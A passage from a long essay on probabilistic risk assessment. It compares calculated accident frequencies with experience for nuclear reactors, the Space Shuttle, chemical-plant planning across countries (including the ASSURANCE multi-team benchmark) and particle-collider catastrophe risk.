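He starts by treating every possible accident rate as equally likely. He then weights each rate by how well it would have predicted the number of accidents that actually happened. After $n$ accidents in $T$ reactor-years, the probability of a rate $\lambda$ is proportional to

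$$\lambda^{n} e^{-\lambda T}$$

Finally, he adds up the probability of all rates at or below Areva's figure. He counts eight core-damage accidents by 2012, or about one per 1,900 reactor-years. They include the three reactors at Fukushima, two smaller accidents at Saint-Laurent in France and one at Greifswald in East Germany. Even when he counts Fukushima as a single accident, the probability that the true rate is at or below Areva's figure is about 3 in $10^{18}$.

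This result hardly depends on the starting assumption. An analyst could instead treat each tenfold range of rates as equally likely at the start, so that a rate between one in a million and one in 100,000 is initially as likely as one between one in 10,000 and one in 1,000. The probability would then be about 2 in $10^{15}$, which is still negligible.

A more serious objection is that Raju combined very different reactors. No EPR or AP1000 had operated by 2012. The Saint-Laurent reactors were gas-cooled and graphite-moderated, and Chernobyl had no Western-style containment. Strictly speaking, he refuted the claim that past reactors were on average as safe as Areva says the EPR is, which Areva did not claim.

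Raju anticipates this objection and repeats the calculation with an accident rate that falls as the industry gains experience. The manufacturers' figures still fail by an enormous margin. But he assumes that reactors have become at most 50 times safer. By his count, there were five accidents in the first 5,000 reactor-years, or one per 1,000, so the lowest rate he allows is one per 50,000. Areva's figure is 28 times lower than that, so his assumption nearly rules out Areva's figure in advance.

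His own list also suggests that reactors have become safer. After the first five accidents, Fukushima was the only one in the next 10,000 reactor-years. Starting the second period just after an accident somewhat exaggerates the drop, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a drop this large.

Critics can also dispute what belongs on the list. One of the accidents at Saint-Laurent melted only 50 kilograms of fuel. Raju includes Three Mile Island among the large releases of radioactivity, although the containment held and Bartel reports no significant dose to the public. He also insists on counting Fukushima as three accidents, because each reactor contributed to the total operating experience. That is right for calculating the average rate, but one wave caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence when judging how surprising the record is. These choices change the observed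 rate by a factor of two or three, which matters when testing a claimed rate of one in 5,000 but not a claimed rate of one in a million.

The last objection is that many PRAs were never meant to predict the total accident frequency. TEPCO's figure covered only causes inside the plant, so a flood doesn't show that it was wrong. This objection doesn't apply to Areva's figure, which also covers outside hazards. Westinghouse also considered floods, earthquakes and high winds, and concluded that they added little risk. A company that publishes a partial frequency as if it were the whole risk misleads its readers even if the arithmetic is right.

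The record is therefore strong evidence that reactors in general have melted down more often than once per million reactor-years. It can't show that the estimates for new designs are wrong, but nothing has confirmed them either, and earlier estimates that low have held up poorly.

### The Space Shuttle

A spacecraft that flies several times a year and fails fairly often provides a quicker test of calculated frequencies. NASA tried numerical risk estimates in the 1960s and disliked the results. Bartel writes that NASA's fault trees gave very uncertain numbers, and that the agency backed away from fault trees around the time the nuclear industry adopted them. Opponents of nuclear power used this as an argument against reactor PRA.

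Trudy Bell and Karl Esch described one such episode in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 1989. General Electric had calculated that NASA had less than a 5 percent chance of landing astronauts on the Moon and bringing them home safely. NASA's leaders feared that the figure would do great damage if it became public, and they stopped the work. Apollo crews then succeeded in six of seven attempts to land, and the crew of the seventh, Apollo 13, survived. With a 5 percent chance of success each time, the probability of six or more successes would have been about one in 10 million. Even allowing for improvements that engineers made to the spacecraft after the estimate, it was probably much too pessimistic, and NASA had some reason to distrust the method.

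For the Shuttle, NASA relied instead on lists of failure modes. Engineers considered what would happen if each part failed. They put any part whose failure alone could destroy the Shuttle on a list of critical items, and managers had to approve a written reason for accepting the risk. The method resembles the single-failure criterion, and it identified the part whose failure destroyed *Challenger*. In December 1982 NASA listed the joint between segments of the booster rockets as critical because its second rubber seal might not work if the first failed. Three months later, managers waived the requirement for a backup. The joint was one of hundreds of critical items, and the list included no failure frequencies to show which needed attention first.

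*Challenger* broke apart on 28 January 1986, on the Shuttle's 25th flight, killing all seven people aboard. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the presidential commission that investigated, asked people at NASA how likely they had thought a flight was to end in the loss of the vehicle. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle*, an appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that working engineers said roughly one in 100 and managers said one in 100,000. At the managers' rate, he pointed out, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for about 300 years and expected to lose only one.

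The people who worked most closely with the hardware also disagreed with one another. Engineers at NASA's Marshall center told Feynman that the probability of a main engine failure was one in 300, an engineer at the manufacturer said one in 10,000, and an independent consultant said one or two in 100. Managers again said one in 100,000.

The 24 successful flights before *Challenger* were too few to settle the argument, because they could give 95 percent confidence only that the risk of failure per flight was below about one in 8. But NASA had other evidence. Feynman cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights, or about one in 24. Allowing for early design errors and special care, Feynman thought that a solid rocket might achieve a failure rate of one in 100, but probably not one in 1,000. NASA replied that a vehicle with people aboard must have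 a chance of success very close to 1, and Feynman asked whether this meant that the chance was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

He also argued that a machine with a fairly high risk of failure will usually show warning signs. Hot gas had eroded the booster seals on several flights. On one flight it had burned a third of the way through a seal, and managers described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant there was no safety factor.

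The Shuttle flew 135 times between 1981 and 2011, and NASA lost a second orbiter, *Columbia*, in 2003. Two losses in 135 flights is a rate of about one in 68. At the engineers' rate of one in 100, the chance of two or more losses would have been 39 percent. At the managers' rate, it would have been less than one in a million. The engineers were much nearer the truth, although 135 flights are so few that the record is compatible with any constant risk between about one in 19 and one in 560.

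NASA returned to PRA after *Challenger*. In 1995 a contractor, SAIC, estimated the risk of losing a Shuttle at about one in 145 per flight. In 2011 Teri Hamlin and colleagues at NASA used the agency's final risk model to recalculate the risk of earlier flights, adding back the faults that engineers had since corrected. They put the risk at about one in 90 for the last flights and roughly one in 10 for the earliest. By that estimate, the first crews faced a risk about 10,000 times greater than managers claimed and ten times greater than the engineers thought.

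The retrospective figure of one in 10 fits the record, since at that risk NASA would have had a 27 percent chance of losing no more than one Shuttle in the first 25 flights. But the fit is not independent evidence for PRA, because the analysts already knew how both vehicles had been lost. The retrospective analysis also suggests that the 1995 estimate was too optimistic. If the risk was still one in 90 after 16 more years of improvements, it was probably higher than one in 145 when SAIC calculated it.

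### Method and incentives

NASA's managers based their figure of one in 100,000 for the Shuttle on what they called engineering judgment, not on a PRA. They had given up on numerical analysis for crewed flights. The figure is often cited as a failure of risk calculation, but it is better evidence against unsupported numbers than against fault trees.

A risk calculation could have helped on the night before *Challenger*'s last launch. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, feared that cold would stiffen the seals, and at first advised against launching. But the discussion focused on flights with damaged seals, where the link to temperature was hard to see. When investigators included the undamaged flights, they found damage on all four launches below 65 °F and on only three of the 20 warmer ones. In *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce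 Hoadley (1989) used the data available before the launch to estimate at least a 13 percent chance of catastrophic seal failure at the forecast temperature of 31 °F, compared with about 2 percent at 60 °F. They had to extrapolate well below any earlier launch temperature, and they already knew which part had failed. But even a rough version of their estimate would have made a risk estimate of one in 100,000 indefensible.

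A detailed calculation can also produce results that its sponsor does not want. The AEC hoped that the *Reactor Safety Study* would reassure the public. Commissioner James Ramey told his colleagues, "If it shows just one human life [lost], I'm against it." In May 1973, before his team had done much of its fault-tree work, Rasmussen gave the commissioners a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health effects. The draft of August 1974 put the chance of a core melt at one in 17,000, far higher than he or the AEC had expected. By tracing small leaks and human errors one by one, the team had found that it could not keep the optimistic belief that suited everyone involved.

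Incentives cannot explain every bad estimate. General Electric had no obvious reason to exaggerate the danger to the Apollo astronauts, yet its figure was far too pessimistic. Its figure for failed reactor shutdowns was far too optimistic, and in that case a high estimate could have led to expensive new requirements for its customers. Poor data and missing causes can produce an error in either direction, but an analyst with an interest in the answer is more likely to look for errors that make it unfavorable than for errors that make it favorable.

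A PRA gives such an analyst a lot of room to lower the result. Suppose that the frequency of an accident is the product of six uncertain numbers, and that the analyst chooses a value for each that is three times too low. Each choice may look defensible, but the product is $3^6 = 729$ times too low. Worst-case doses become absurdly high in the same way when every assumption is pessimistic. But operators will eventually notice if they measure much less radiation than expected, whereas a frequency that is 729 times too low can go unnoticed for decades.

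Devanney gives some evidence that estimates depend on who makes them. When inspectors find a fault at an American plant, the owner and the NRC each calculate how much it raised the core damage frequency, and a higher figure can bring closer oversight. In five serious cases he shows, the two figures always differed by more than a factor of ten, and in one the NRC's was 800 times higher. His conclusion that both sets of numbers are meaningless goes too far, partly because he chose cases that the NRC had rated as serious, where its own figure was likely to be high. The gap is still too large for a regulator to accept an owner's number without checking it.

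Raju proposes checking whether companies will risk money on their own figures. A 2010 Indian law made reactor suppliers liable for up to about 25 billion rupees if faulty equipment caused an accident. If the chance of an accident were one in 10 million a year, the figure given for Kudankulam, fair insurance against the full amount would cost 2,500 rupees a year, or roughly $40. Foreign suppliers still refused to accept the liability, which blocked new contracts with French and American companies for years. They may have feared that a future government would ignore the cap, or that courts would blame them for an operator's mistakes. But neither fear would matter much to a company that was confident it would have no more than one accident in a million years.

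## Do independent analysts agree? Evidence from chemical plants

Most serious accidents are too rare for researchers to check their calculated frequencies against experience, but a quicker test is to have several teams of analysts estimate the frequencies for the same plant. If one team's estimate is 1,000 times another's, at least one must be badly wrong. Agreement would not prove the teams right, since they could share a mistake.

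Chemical plants provide some of the best evidence on whether independent analysts agree. Towns often surround the plants, so regulators have to decide how close people may live to a tank of ammonia or chlorine. Countries with similar plants have decided this in very different ways.

### The American worst case

The US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Risk Management Program covers roughly 12,000 facilities that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals, according to *EPA, “Common Sense” is Protecting Communities and Workers from Chemical Disasters* (Minovi, 2026). Each company must calculate how far a worst-case release would spread, and the regulation, 40 CFR Part 68, sets most of the assumptions.

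According to J. J. Keller's *Risk Management Program*, the company starts its worst-case analysis with the single vessel or pipe that holds the most. If the contents are a toxic gas, it assumes that all of it escapes over ten minutes, so a tank with 100 tonnes of ammonia would release 10 tonnes a minute. It normally also assumes very stable air and a wind of only 1.5 meters per second, so that the cloud drifts slowly and hardly mixes with clean air. Unless it uses EPA's standard method, it must also assume the highest temperature of the past three years. Air that stable occurs mainly at night and record temperatures come in the afternoon, so these pessimistic assumptions combine to describe weather that could hardly occur.

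According to SCDHEC, South Carolina's former environmental regulator, a company may count only administrative controls, such as a limit on how full a tank may be, and passive safeguards, such as a wall that holds spilled liquid. It gets no credit for automatic valves, water sprays or alert operators.

Even so, an accident could be worse than the official worst case. EPA tells companies to count only the largest vessel, even if a pipe with a closed valve connects it to another. An earthquake that broke ten tanks would therefore release more than the official worst case assumes, much as a common-cause failure goes beyond what the single-failure criterion covers.

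The same regulation requires an "alternative" scenario, which must be more likely than the worst case but should still, if possible, have effects beyond the plant's fence. The company might choose a split hose at a truck-loading station. It may assume typical weather and include the effect of automatic valves and sprays if they would survive the accident. It must consider its own accident record but need not estimate the scenario's frequency. The company therefore makes most of the choices in this more realistic scenario, unlike in the worst case, where the regulator makes most of them.

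The results of both scenarios go to emergency planners and affect how much the company has to do. A process can qualify for the lightest requirements if no homes or public places lie within its worst-case distance and it has had no recent accident with serious off-site effects. The company does not have to move a tank or keep houses away from it because of either scenario.

EPA's *Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026), a proposal published on 24 February, would cut back prevention rules the agency adopted in 2024. For example, existing facilities would no longer have to study safer technologies, according to Harvard EELP's *EPA Proposed to Revise Its Accidental Release Prevention Requirements* (2026). The proposal's summary of its changes mentions neither the worst-case scenario nor the alternative scenario. A late-September page from the campaign group Earthjustice, *Five Things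 to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*, still describes the changes as proposed.

### How European countries draw the line

The European Union's Seveso rules, named after an Italian town contaminated by a chemical release in 1976, require planners to consider major accidents, but methods differ between countries.

Dutch planners use risk contours. An analyst calculates the yearly probability that an accident would kill someone who stayed at a given spot around the clock, and then joins the points where that probability is the same. Lauridsen, Kozine and colleagues (2002), in *Assessment of Uncertainties in Risk Analysis of Chemical Establishments*, give the limits of the time as one in a million a year for new plants and one in 100,000 for existing ones. The Dutch also limited the yearly frequency $F$ of accidents that kill $N$ or more people:

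$$F \leq \frac{10^{-3}}{N^2}$$

The limit therefore allows an accident with ten or more deaths at most once in 100,000 years, and one with 100 or more deaths at most once in 10 million years. It resembles Farmer's limit for reactors, but its exponent of 2 makes it even stricter for large accidents.

British law requires companies to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers usually call the test ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". A company must take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit, a standard that goes back to a 1949 court case about a coal mine. Suppose an accident expected once in 10,000 years would kill 50 people, and a £400,000 valve would prevent nine in ten such accidents. Over 25 years the valve would save an average of 0.11 lives. If the regulator values a life at £2 million, the benefit is about £225,000. The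 valve costs less than twice that, so the company would probably have to fit it. If the accident is instead expected once in 100,000 years, the cost is about 18 times the benefit, and the company could probably refuse.

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's safety regulator, traditionally draws three planning zones around chemical plants. From the innermost zone outward, the chance of a dangerous dose at each zone's outer edge is 10, 1 and 0.3 in a million a year.

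If little is known about a planned plant, German national guidance recommends keeping homes between 200 and 1,500 meters away, depending on the substance. The distances are calculated from leaks, typically through a hole about 25 millimeters across. The guidance excludes the sudden bursting of a tank as sufficiently unlikely in a well-run German plant. By the standard formula for flow through a hole that size, a tank of ammonia at 20 °C would lose about 9 kilograms a second. Under the American rule, the same tank, if it held 100 tonnes, would be assumed to lose 167 kilograms a second. Neither regulator calculates a frequency, but they disagree about which accidents are credible.

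French planners also worked from selected accidents until 21 September 2001, when some 300 tonnes of ammonium nitrate exploded at the AZF fertilizer factory in Toulouse, killing 31 people and injuring about 2,500. The city had grown around the factory, and planners had concentrated on leaks of toxic gas, not on an explosion in the warehouse that held the ammonium nitrate. A 2003 law required companies to consider the probability of accidents as well as their severity, and gave authorities new powers to buy out or protect nearby homes.

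Since then, France has moved toward probabilities but kept a worst-case check on them. Analysts put each accident into one of five probability classes. Planners can leave out an accident in the lowest class, below one in 100,000 a year, only if either a passive barrier prevents it, or at least two technical safeguards prevent it and it would stay in that class even if the best of them failed.

The reform would have helped at Toulouse only if analysts had put the explosion on their list, and in that case they could also have designed for it under the old method.

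### One ammonia plant, seven teams

Between 1998 and 2001, seven teams from six countries analyzed the same ammonia plant for a European project called ASSURANCE. The teams included the HSE, research institutes, a university and a consulting firm. Lauridsen and colleagues, who coordinated the project and compared the results, report that the plant was real but its owners wanted to stay anonymous. It supplied a fertilizer factory and had a 15,000-tonne refrigerated tank, ten pressurized tanks of up to 100 tonnes each, a pipeline, and terminals for ships and trucks.

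All the teams had the same documents and a chance to visit the site. Each analyzed the plant by its own method and also studied 11 accidents that all had in common. Six teams calculated frequencies. After seeing how far apart these were, the coordinators fixed some of the assumptions, such as the length of each pipe and the number of deliveries, and the teams calculated again. The table gives the ratio of the highest estimate to the lowest for some of the accidents:

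| Accident | First round | With common assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Break in a 10-inch pipe | 20,000 | 6 |
| Break in the main feed pipe | 42 | 26 |
| Burst pressurized tank | 26 | 33 |
| Broken connection to a ship | 1,400 | 615 |
| Broken connection to a truck | 25,000 | 14,000 |
| Burst truck tank | 150 | 3,100 |

The estimates for the 10-inch pipe show that a large disagreement may have little to do with engineering. One team considered 10 meters of pipe, while others considered up to 900. Some teams assumed the pipe was in constant use, but one assumed it was used for only 20 hours a year. People who knew the plant could have settled these facts quickly, and once the teams agreed on them, their estimates nearly matched.

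The truck connection was harder to estimate. One team split the accident into four causes, including a truck moving off while still attached and a worker joining the pipes badly. It found failure records for only one cause and guessed the rest, and the guesses largely determined its estimate of about one accident in 480 years. Lauridsen and colleagues call this estimate exceptionally pessimistic. Without it, the ratio of the highest to the lowest estimate would drop from 14,000 to 40. But the lowest estimate is harder to believe, given how often people make mistakes when connecting hoses. With ten deliveries a year, it implies one failure in 67 million deliveries, whereas the pessimistic estimate implies one in about 4,800.

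Close agreement can also be misleading. In the second round, three teams put the chance that a pressurized tank would burst at exactly one in a million a year. All three had started from the same rate of 5 in 10 million per tank and assumed two tanks in use, so an error in that rate would make all three answers wrong.

The teams agreed much more closely on which accidents were most likely. In the second round, all six ranked the broken ship connection as the most likely, although their estimates of its frequency ranged from about once in 125 years to once in 77,000 years. This supports the NRC's 1979 advice to use PRA mainly for comparisons.

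The seventh team used a worst-case approach and rated each accident by how many independent failures it required. It ranked the broken ship connection among the least likely accidents, because it required more than three failures, and the burst truck tank among the most likely, although the other six teams had all ranked it near the bottom in the first round. Lauridsen and colleagues explain that the seventh team had counted barriers without considering how good each one was. Four weak safeguards can easily fail together more often than one strong one fails, so a planner who used this ranking might have spent money on the wrong part of the plant.

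### How far would the gas spread?

A worst-case analyst does not need failure rates, but still has to calculate how far the gas would travel. For this comparison, the six other teams used the same two sets of weather conditions and the same gas concentrations. One concentration, 6,200 parts per million, would kill about 1 percent of people exposed for half an hour. The teams' estimates of the distance to this concentration still ranged from 570 to 3,800 meters for a burst pressurized tank in light wind and stable air. If a planner kept everyone beyond that distance, the cleared circle would cover 1 square kilometer by the shortest estimate and 45 by the longest.

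The teams disagreed most about a ship's tank that spills cold ammonia onto water. Their estimates of how much would evaporate ranged from 8 to 60 percent. In a moderate wind, the calculated distances to a given concentration ran from 185 to 3,100 meters, a factor of 17. The disagreement widened under the more pessimistic assumption of light wind and stable air, where the distances ran from 65 to 10,000 meters, a factor of 154. Two teams gave exactly 10,000 meters for both that concentration and a much lower one, which suggests that the cloud had reached the maximum distance their models covered.

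Much of the disagreement about the 15,000-tonne tank came from how the teams interpreted "catastrophic rupture". Some assumed that the whole tank disappeared at once. Others assumed that the inner steel tank failed but the surrounding concrete wall held the liquid, and one assumed that 40 percent of the roof broke. Estimates of the lethal distance ranged from 250 to 4,755 meters.

The American rule would not fully solve this problem. EPA lets a company treat a refrigerated gas as an evaporating pool if a passive barrier holds the liquid and the pool is more than a centimeter deep. Otherwise the company must assume that all of it becomes gas in ten minutes, which for this tank would mean a release of 25 tonnes a second. The assumed release rate therefore depends on whether the concrete wall survives whatever breaks the tank.

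Estimates of frequency varied more overall than estimates of distance. For the median accident, the highest frequency estimate was 44 times the lowest, and the longest distance estimate was about 10 times the shortest. But planners work with areas, and a tenfold difference in distance is a hundredfold difference in area. By that measure, the worst-case analysts agreed no better than the probabilistic ones.

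### One tank, both ways

The two methods can lead planners to protect very different areas around the same tank. If a planner protects everyone within the calculated lethal distance of a pressurized tank holding 100 tonnes of ammonia, a house 1,000 meters away is inside the zone according to three of the six teams and outside it according to the other three. The zone from the American calculation would extend much farther, because its limit for ammonia is only about 200 parts per million.

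A Dutch analyst would ask how often the tank bursts. Take the common rate of 5 in 10 million a year, and suppose that the wind blows toward the house a tenth of the time and that the cloud would then kill an occupant in three cases out of ten. The yearly risk of death is

$$0.0000005 \times 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.000000015$$

or about one in 67 million, far below the Dutch limit. In fact, no house near this tank could exceed the limit because of a burst, since even certain death whenever the tank burst would give a risk of only one in two million a year. The worst-case planner would protect between 1 and 45 square kilometers, and the Dutch planner would protect none.

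One team estimated that such a tank would burst about 13 times as often. At that rate, the Dutch limit would apply wherever a burst had at least a 15 percent chance of killing someone, which would create a protected zone close to the tank. Whether the zone exists therefore depends on a burst rate that nobody can check at a single plant.

A real contour includes every accident at the plant, which makes the difference between the methods smaller. The table sets each team's lethal distance for the burst tank beside the average radius of its one-in-a-million contour for the whole plant:

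| Team | Worst case, one burst tank | Risk contour, whole plant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,650 m | 1,325 m |
| 2 | 820 m | 925 m |
| 3 | 3,800 m | 1,676 m |
| 4 | 1,360 m | 820 m |
| 5 | 570 m | 1,150 m |

Worst-case analysis gave the longer distance for only three of the five teams, though people generally expect it to, including Lauridsen and colleagues. The two methods gave distances within 600 meters of each other for every team except the third, while the worst-case distances differed by as much as 3,230 meters between teams. A resident's protection could therefore depend more on which team the planner hired than on which method the country had chosen.

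The longest contour radius is only about twice the shortest, even though the teams disagreed widely about the frequencies of individual accidents. A contour combines many accidents, so some errors cancel. Risk also usually falls quickly with distance, so even a large error in frequency may move the contour only a little. The teams agreed much less on the one-in-100,000 contour, which the Dutch used for existing plants, with radii ranging from 125 to 1,310 meters.

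The teams also calculated how many people an accident might kill, using an invented and unusually dense population. For accidents expected once in 100,000 years, their answers ranged from 20 deaths to 2,000. The Dutch limit was 10, so the plant would have failed by every team's estimate. This range matters most for a plant close to the limit.

### Where the judgment goes

Lauridsen and colleagues rated how much each source of disagreement affected the final risk. They rated the definition of the accident highest, above any failure rate. Worst-case analysis and probabilistic risk assessment both need such a definition, so the largest source of disagreement remains even when analysts don't use probabilities. Analysts also tend to underestimate how much they disagree. In an earlier European exercise on reliability, each team's stated error range was clearly narrower than the spread between the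 teams' answers. The Lewis group had similarly suspected that the error ranges in the *Reactor Safety Study* were too narrow.

Regulators can reduce the spread in results by telling analysts what to assume, whichever method they use. The Netherlands had already published detailed handbooks for risk analysis when *Benchmark risk analysis models* compared five sets of Dutch tools on an imaginary plant. The results differed by about a factor of ten, considerably less than in earlier exercises, and they differed most where the handbooks gave the least guidance. The study concluded that reducing the differences further would be difficult unless the handbooks became legally binding.

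Fixed assumptions move the judgment from the analyst to the regulator. In the American worst case, the regulator has decided that one vessel fails, that it empties in ten minutes, and that the analysis may count the effect of a wall but not that of a valve. These choices are at least public, but regulators disagree too, as the 25-millimeter German leak shows. Worst-case analysis needs fewer judgments than PRA because it leaves out failure rates, but each one can matter more. A regulator who chooses the wrong accident may leave a city unprepared, as happened in Toulouse, whereas an error in one of a hundred failure rates may hardly move the contour.

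Researchers can test gas models by experiment, as they did with fuel cladding. They release ammonia in a desert and measure where it goes. *Pressure-liquefied ammonia jet dispersion* describes how 21 teams from Europe and North America compared their models with such measurements between 2021 and 2024. Analysts doing PRA need both these models and failure rates, and field trials cannot supply the rates. If a national handbook gives a rate that is ten times too low, analysts across the country will agree with each other while underestimating that risk.

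## How to decide when the probability of catastrophe is itself uncertain

Engineers can check parts of a reactor PRA against records of pump and valve failures, but some imagined disasters have no such records. In 1999, Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was preparing to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, and newspapers asked whether it might destroy the Earth. The fact that no earlier collider had done so is weak reassurance, because nobody would survive the first such accident to record it.

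### Could a particle collider destroy the Earth?

Physicists studied the "killer strangelet" most closely. Ordinary nuclei consist of two kinds of quark, and some theorists have suggested that matter with a third kind, the strange quark, would be more stable. A small lump of it might then convert every nucleus it touched until the whole planet was strange matter. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues set out four conditions for this, each of which they thought unlikely. Strange matter would have to be stable, very small lumps of it would have to last at least a short time, a collision would have to be able to make one, and the lump would have to be negatively charged, because nuclei would repel a positively charged lump.

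They also argued from the Moon's survival. Fast iron nuclei from space have struck iron in its surface about $10^{28}$ times without destroying it, compared with about $2 \times 10^{11}$ collisions planned at RHIC. The comparison is inexact, because a strangelet made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might break up before it came to rest, while one made in a collider could be almost stationary. Depending on the assumptions, the Moon's survival limited the chance of disaster over RHIC's planned ten years to somewhere between 2 in 100 billion and 1 in 100,000.

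Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, asked whether such limits on the probability of catastrophe were low enough. The reviewers had calculated limits ten times higher in the first version of their report and said that even 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". With six billion people alive, a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone amounts to 600,000 expected deaths. After Kent, a Cambridge physicist, criticized the phrase, the reviewers withdrew it but declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Another group put the limit at 2 in 100 million for the ten-year run and concluded that RHIC could safely operate for 500 million years, although at that limit a run that long would be expected to destroy the Earth about once.

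These figures are upper limits, like the $3/n$ limit for a clean accident record, and the true risk may be zero. Kent's point was that an upper limit is reassuring only if people would accept a risk that large. He derived a stricter one from British policy on nuclear waste, which tolerated about a one-in-a-million chance per year of an event that would typically kill about five people. For the same average number of deaths, the yearly chance of killing everyone would have to be below

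$$\frac{10^{-6} \times 5}{6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 10^{-15}$$

Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowered this to $10^{-22}$, a step he admitted was controversial.

Others have set the acceptable risk much higher. Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime atomic bomb project, reportedly would have accepted up to a three-in-a-million chance that the first test would ignite the atmosphere. Hans Bethe, who worked on the bomb, thought Compton had made the number up. Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European physics laboratory, discussed an "asteroid test", which allows an artificial risk if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about one in a billion a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable danger does not normally excuse imposing an avoidable one on other people.

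### The chance that the safety argument is wrong

Whatever the limit, somebody has to show that the risk is below it. Suppose a report puts the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. According to Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, that is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let $f$ be the chance that the argument is flawed, $s$ the chance of catastrophe if it is sound, and $d$ the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed. The full probability $p$ is then

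$$p = s\,(1 - f) + d f$$

If the argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-1,000 chance of catastrophe, then

$$p = (10^{-9} \times 0.999) + (10^{-3} \times 10^{-3}) \approx 10^{-6}$$

or about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Almost all the risk now comes from the possibility that the report is wrong. Refining its calculation from one in a billion to one in a trillion would therefore hardly change the answer. The correction matters little when the report's own figure is high, such as one in ten, but it would have overwhelmed General Electric's estimate of one in 400 trillion for a failed reactor shutdown.

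Ord and colleagues argue that an argument can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. Lord Kelvin's theory was inadequate when he calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay heats it. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb understood the physics, but their model left out what one form of lithium would do, and the bomb exploded with 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. NASA lost a Mars probe in 1999 because of a calculation error: one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

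To estimate how often arguments fail, the three philosophers used error rates from medicine as a proxy. One study of medical journals suggested that between one paper in 1,000 and one in 100 would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones do. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1 to 2 percent of the time. Neither rate is strong evidence of how often physicists make mistakes when checking a collider. But the RHIC argument that produced the limit of 2 in 100 million had about 30 steps, and even a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3 percent chance of at least one error.

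The collider papers are a closer sample, and a discouraging one. In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) pointed out that the Earth's survival is poor evidence that such disasters are rare, since observers can exist only on planets that have survived. They argued instead that if disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, yet the Earth formed fairly late. From this they derived an upper limit of one in a trillion a year on the risk from accelerators. Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that this argument was also wrong, because if disasters strike planets at a constant rate after they form, we cannot infer that rate from when the Earth formed. Kent later corrected his own 2003 paper, which had mistakenly doubled one of the RHIC limits.

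But none of these errors made a collider dangerous, which bears on the number in the formula that is harder to estimate, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. In 2008 CERN was about to start a more powerful machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC). Ord and colleagues supposed that society would tolerate an average of 1,000 deaths from running it. With 6.5 billion people alive, the product of the two unknown probabilities could then be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a one-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overly bold to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument for it.

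But 0.15 percent is a strict requirement only for someone who already thinks disaster fairly plausible. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, an essay on probability, explains that someone who finds a flaw in a model should move back toward what they believed before seeing it. In its example of a lottery with a billion players, someone who doubts their model of the lottery still has no reason to think any one player is more likely to win than the others. Likewise, a physicist who would have put the danger of a new collider at one in a billion before reading any safety report should return to that estimate if the report is flawed, not raise it to one in 1,000. In discussing the Moon, Jaffe and colleagues similarly argued that the assumptions that invalidate the comparison with cosmic rays do not make a dangerous strangelet any more likely.

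The formula therefore shows which belief the answer depends on, but not how worried to be. People who have never seen a disaster of the relevant kind can disagree about that belief by a factor of a million.

Ord and colleagues answer three other objections more convincingly. An estimate of one in a billion can rise far more than it can fall, so the chance that the report overstated the danger doesn't cancel out the chance that it understated it. Their argument doesn't forbid dropping a pencil, because no known mechanism makes dropping it more dangerous than holding it. Even if their argument has a 90 percent chance of being wrong, the revised estimate is still about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's.

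Their main remedy is to use several independent arguments, which protect against error much as independent barriers protect a reactor. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008) comes close to this in its treatment of microscopic black holes. Physicists expect any such hole to evaporate at once. If it did not, it would probably carry an electric charge, and similar holes made by cosmic rays would have been stopping inside the Earth and the Sun for billions of years without visible harm. If it were stable and neutral, dangerous holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

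These arguments share some physics, as redundant pumps may share a power supply, but the overlap partly helps here because a black hole would lose its charge by a process much like the one that makes it evaporate. If evaporation failed, the hole would probably stay charged and be easy to stop. Ellis and colleagues gave no probability and concluded that there was "no basis for any conceivable threat". *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal analysis, reports that a CERN committee called the result "proof", although CERN's previous review, in 2003, had relied on evaporation alone for black holes. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Michelangelo Mangano, one of the reviewers, later spoke of odds below $10^{-40}$. No group of physicists can be that sure it has made no mistake. The layered arguments are much better evidence for the LHC's safety than Mangano's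 number or the committee's use of the word "proof".

### Four rules for one decision

Suppose that the experts still disagree, and some put the chance of disaster at one in a billion while others say one in a million. The experiment in question is imaginary. If it is harmless, its discoveries will save 1,000 lives. A small trial beforehand would reveal any danger, but the delay would cost 100 of those lives, and if the danger is real the trial would kill 100 people. The table gives lives saved (+) or lost (−):

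| Option | If harmless | If dangerous | Average at 1 in a billion | Average at 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at full power | +1,000 | −8 billion | +992 | −7,000 |
| Small trial first | +900 | −100 | +900 | +900 |
| Cancel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

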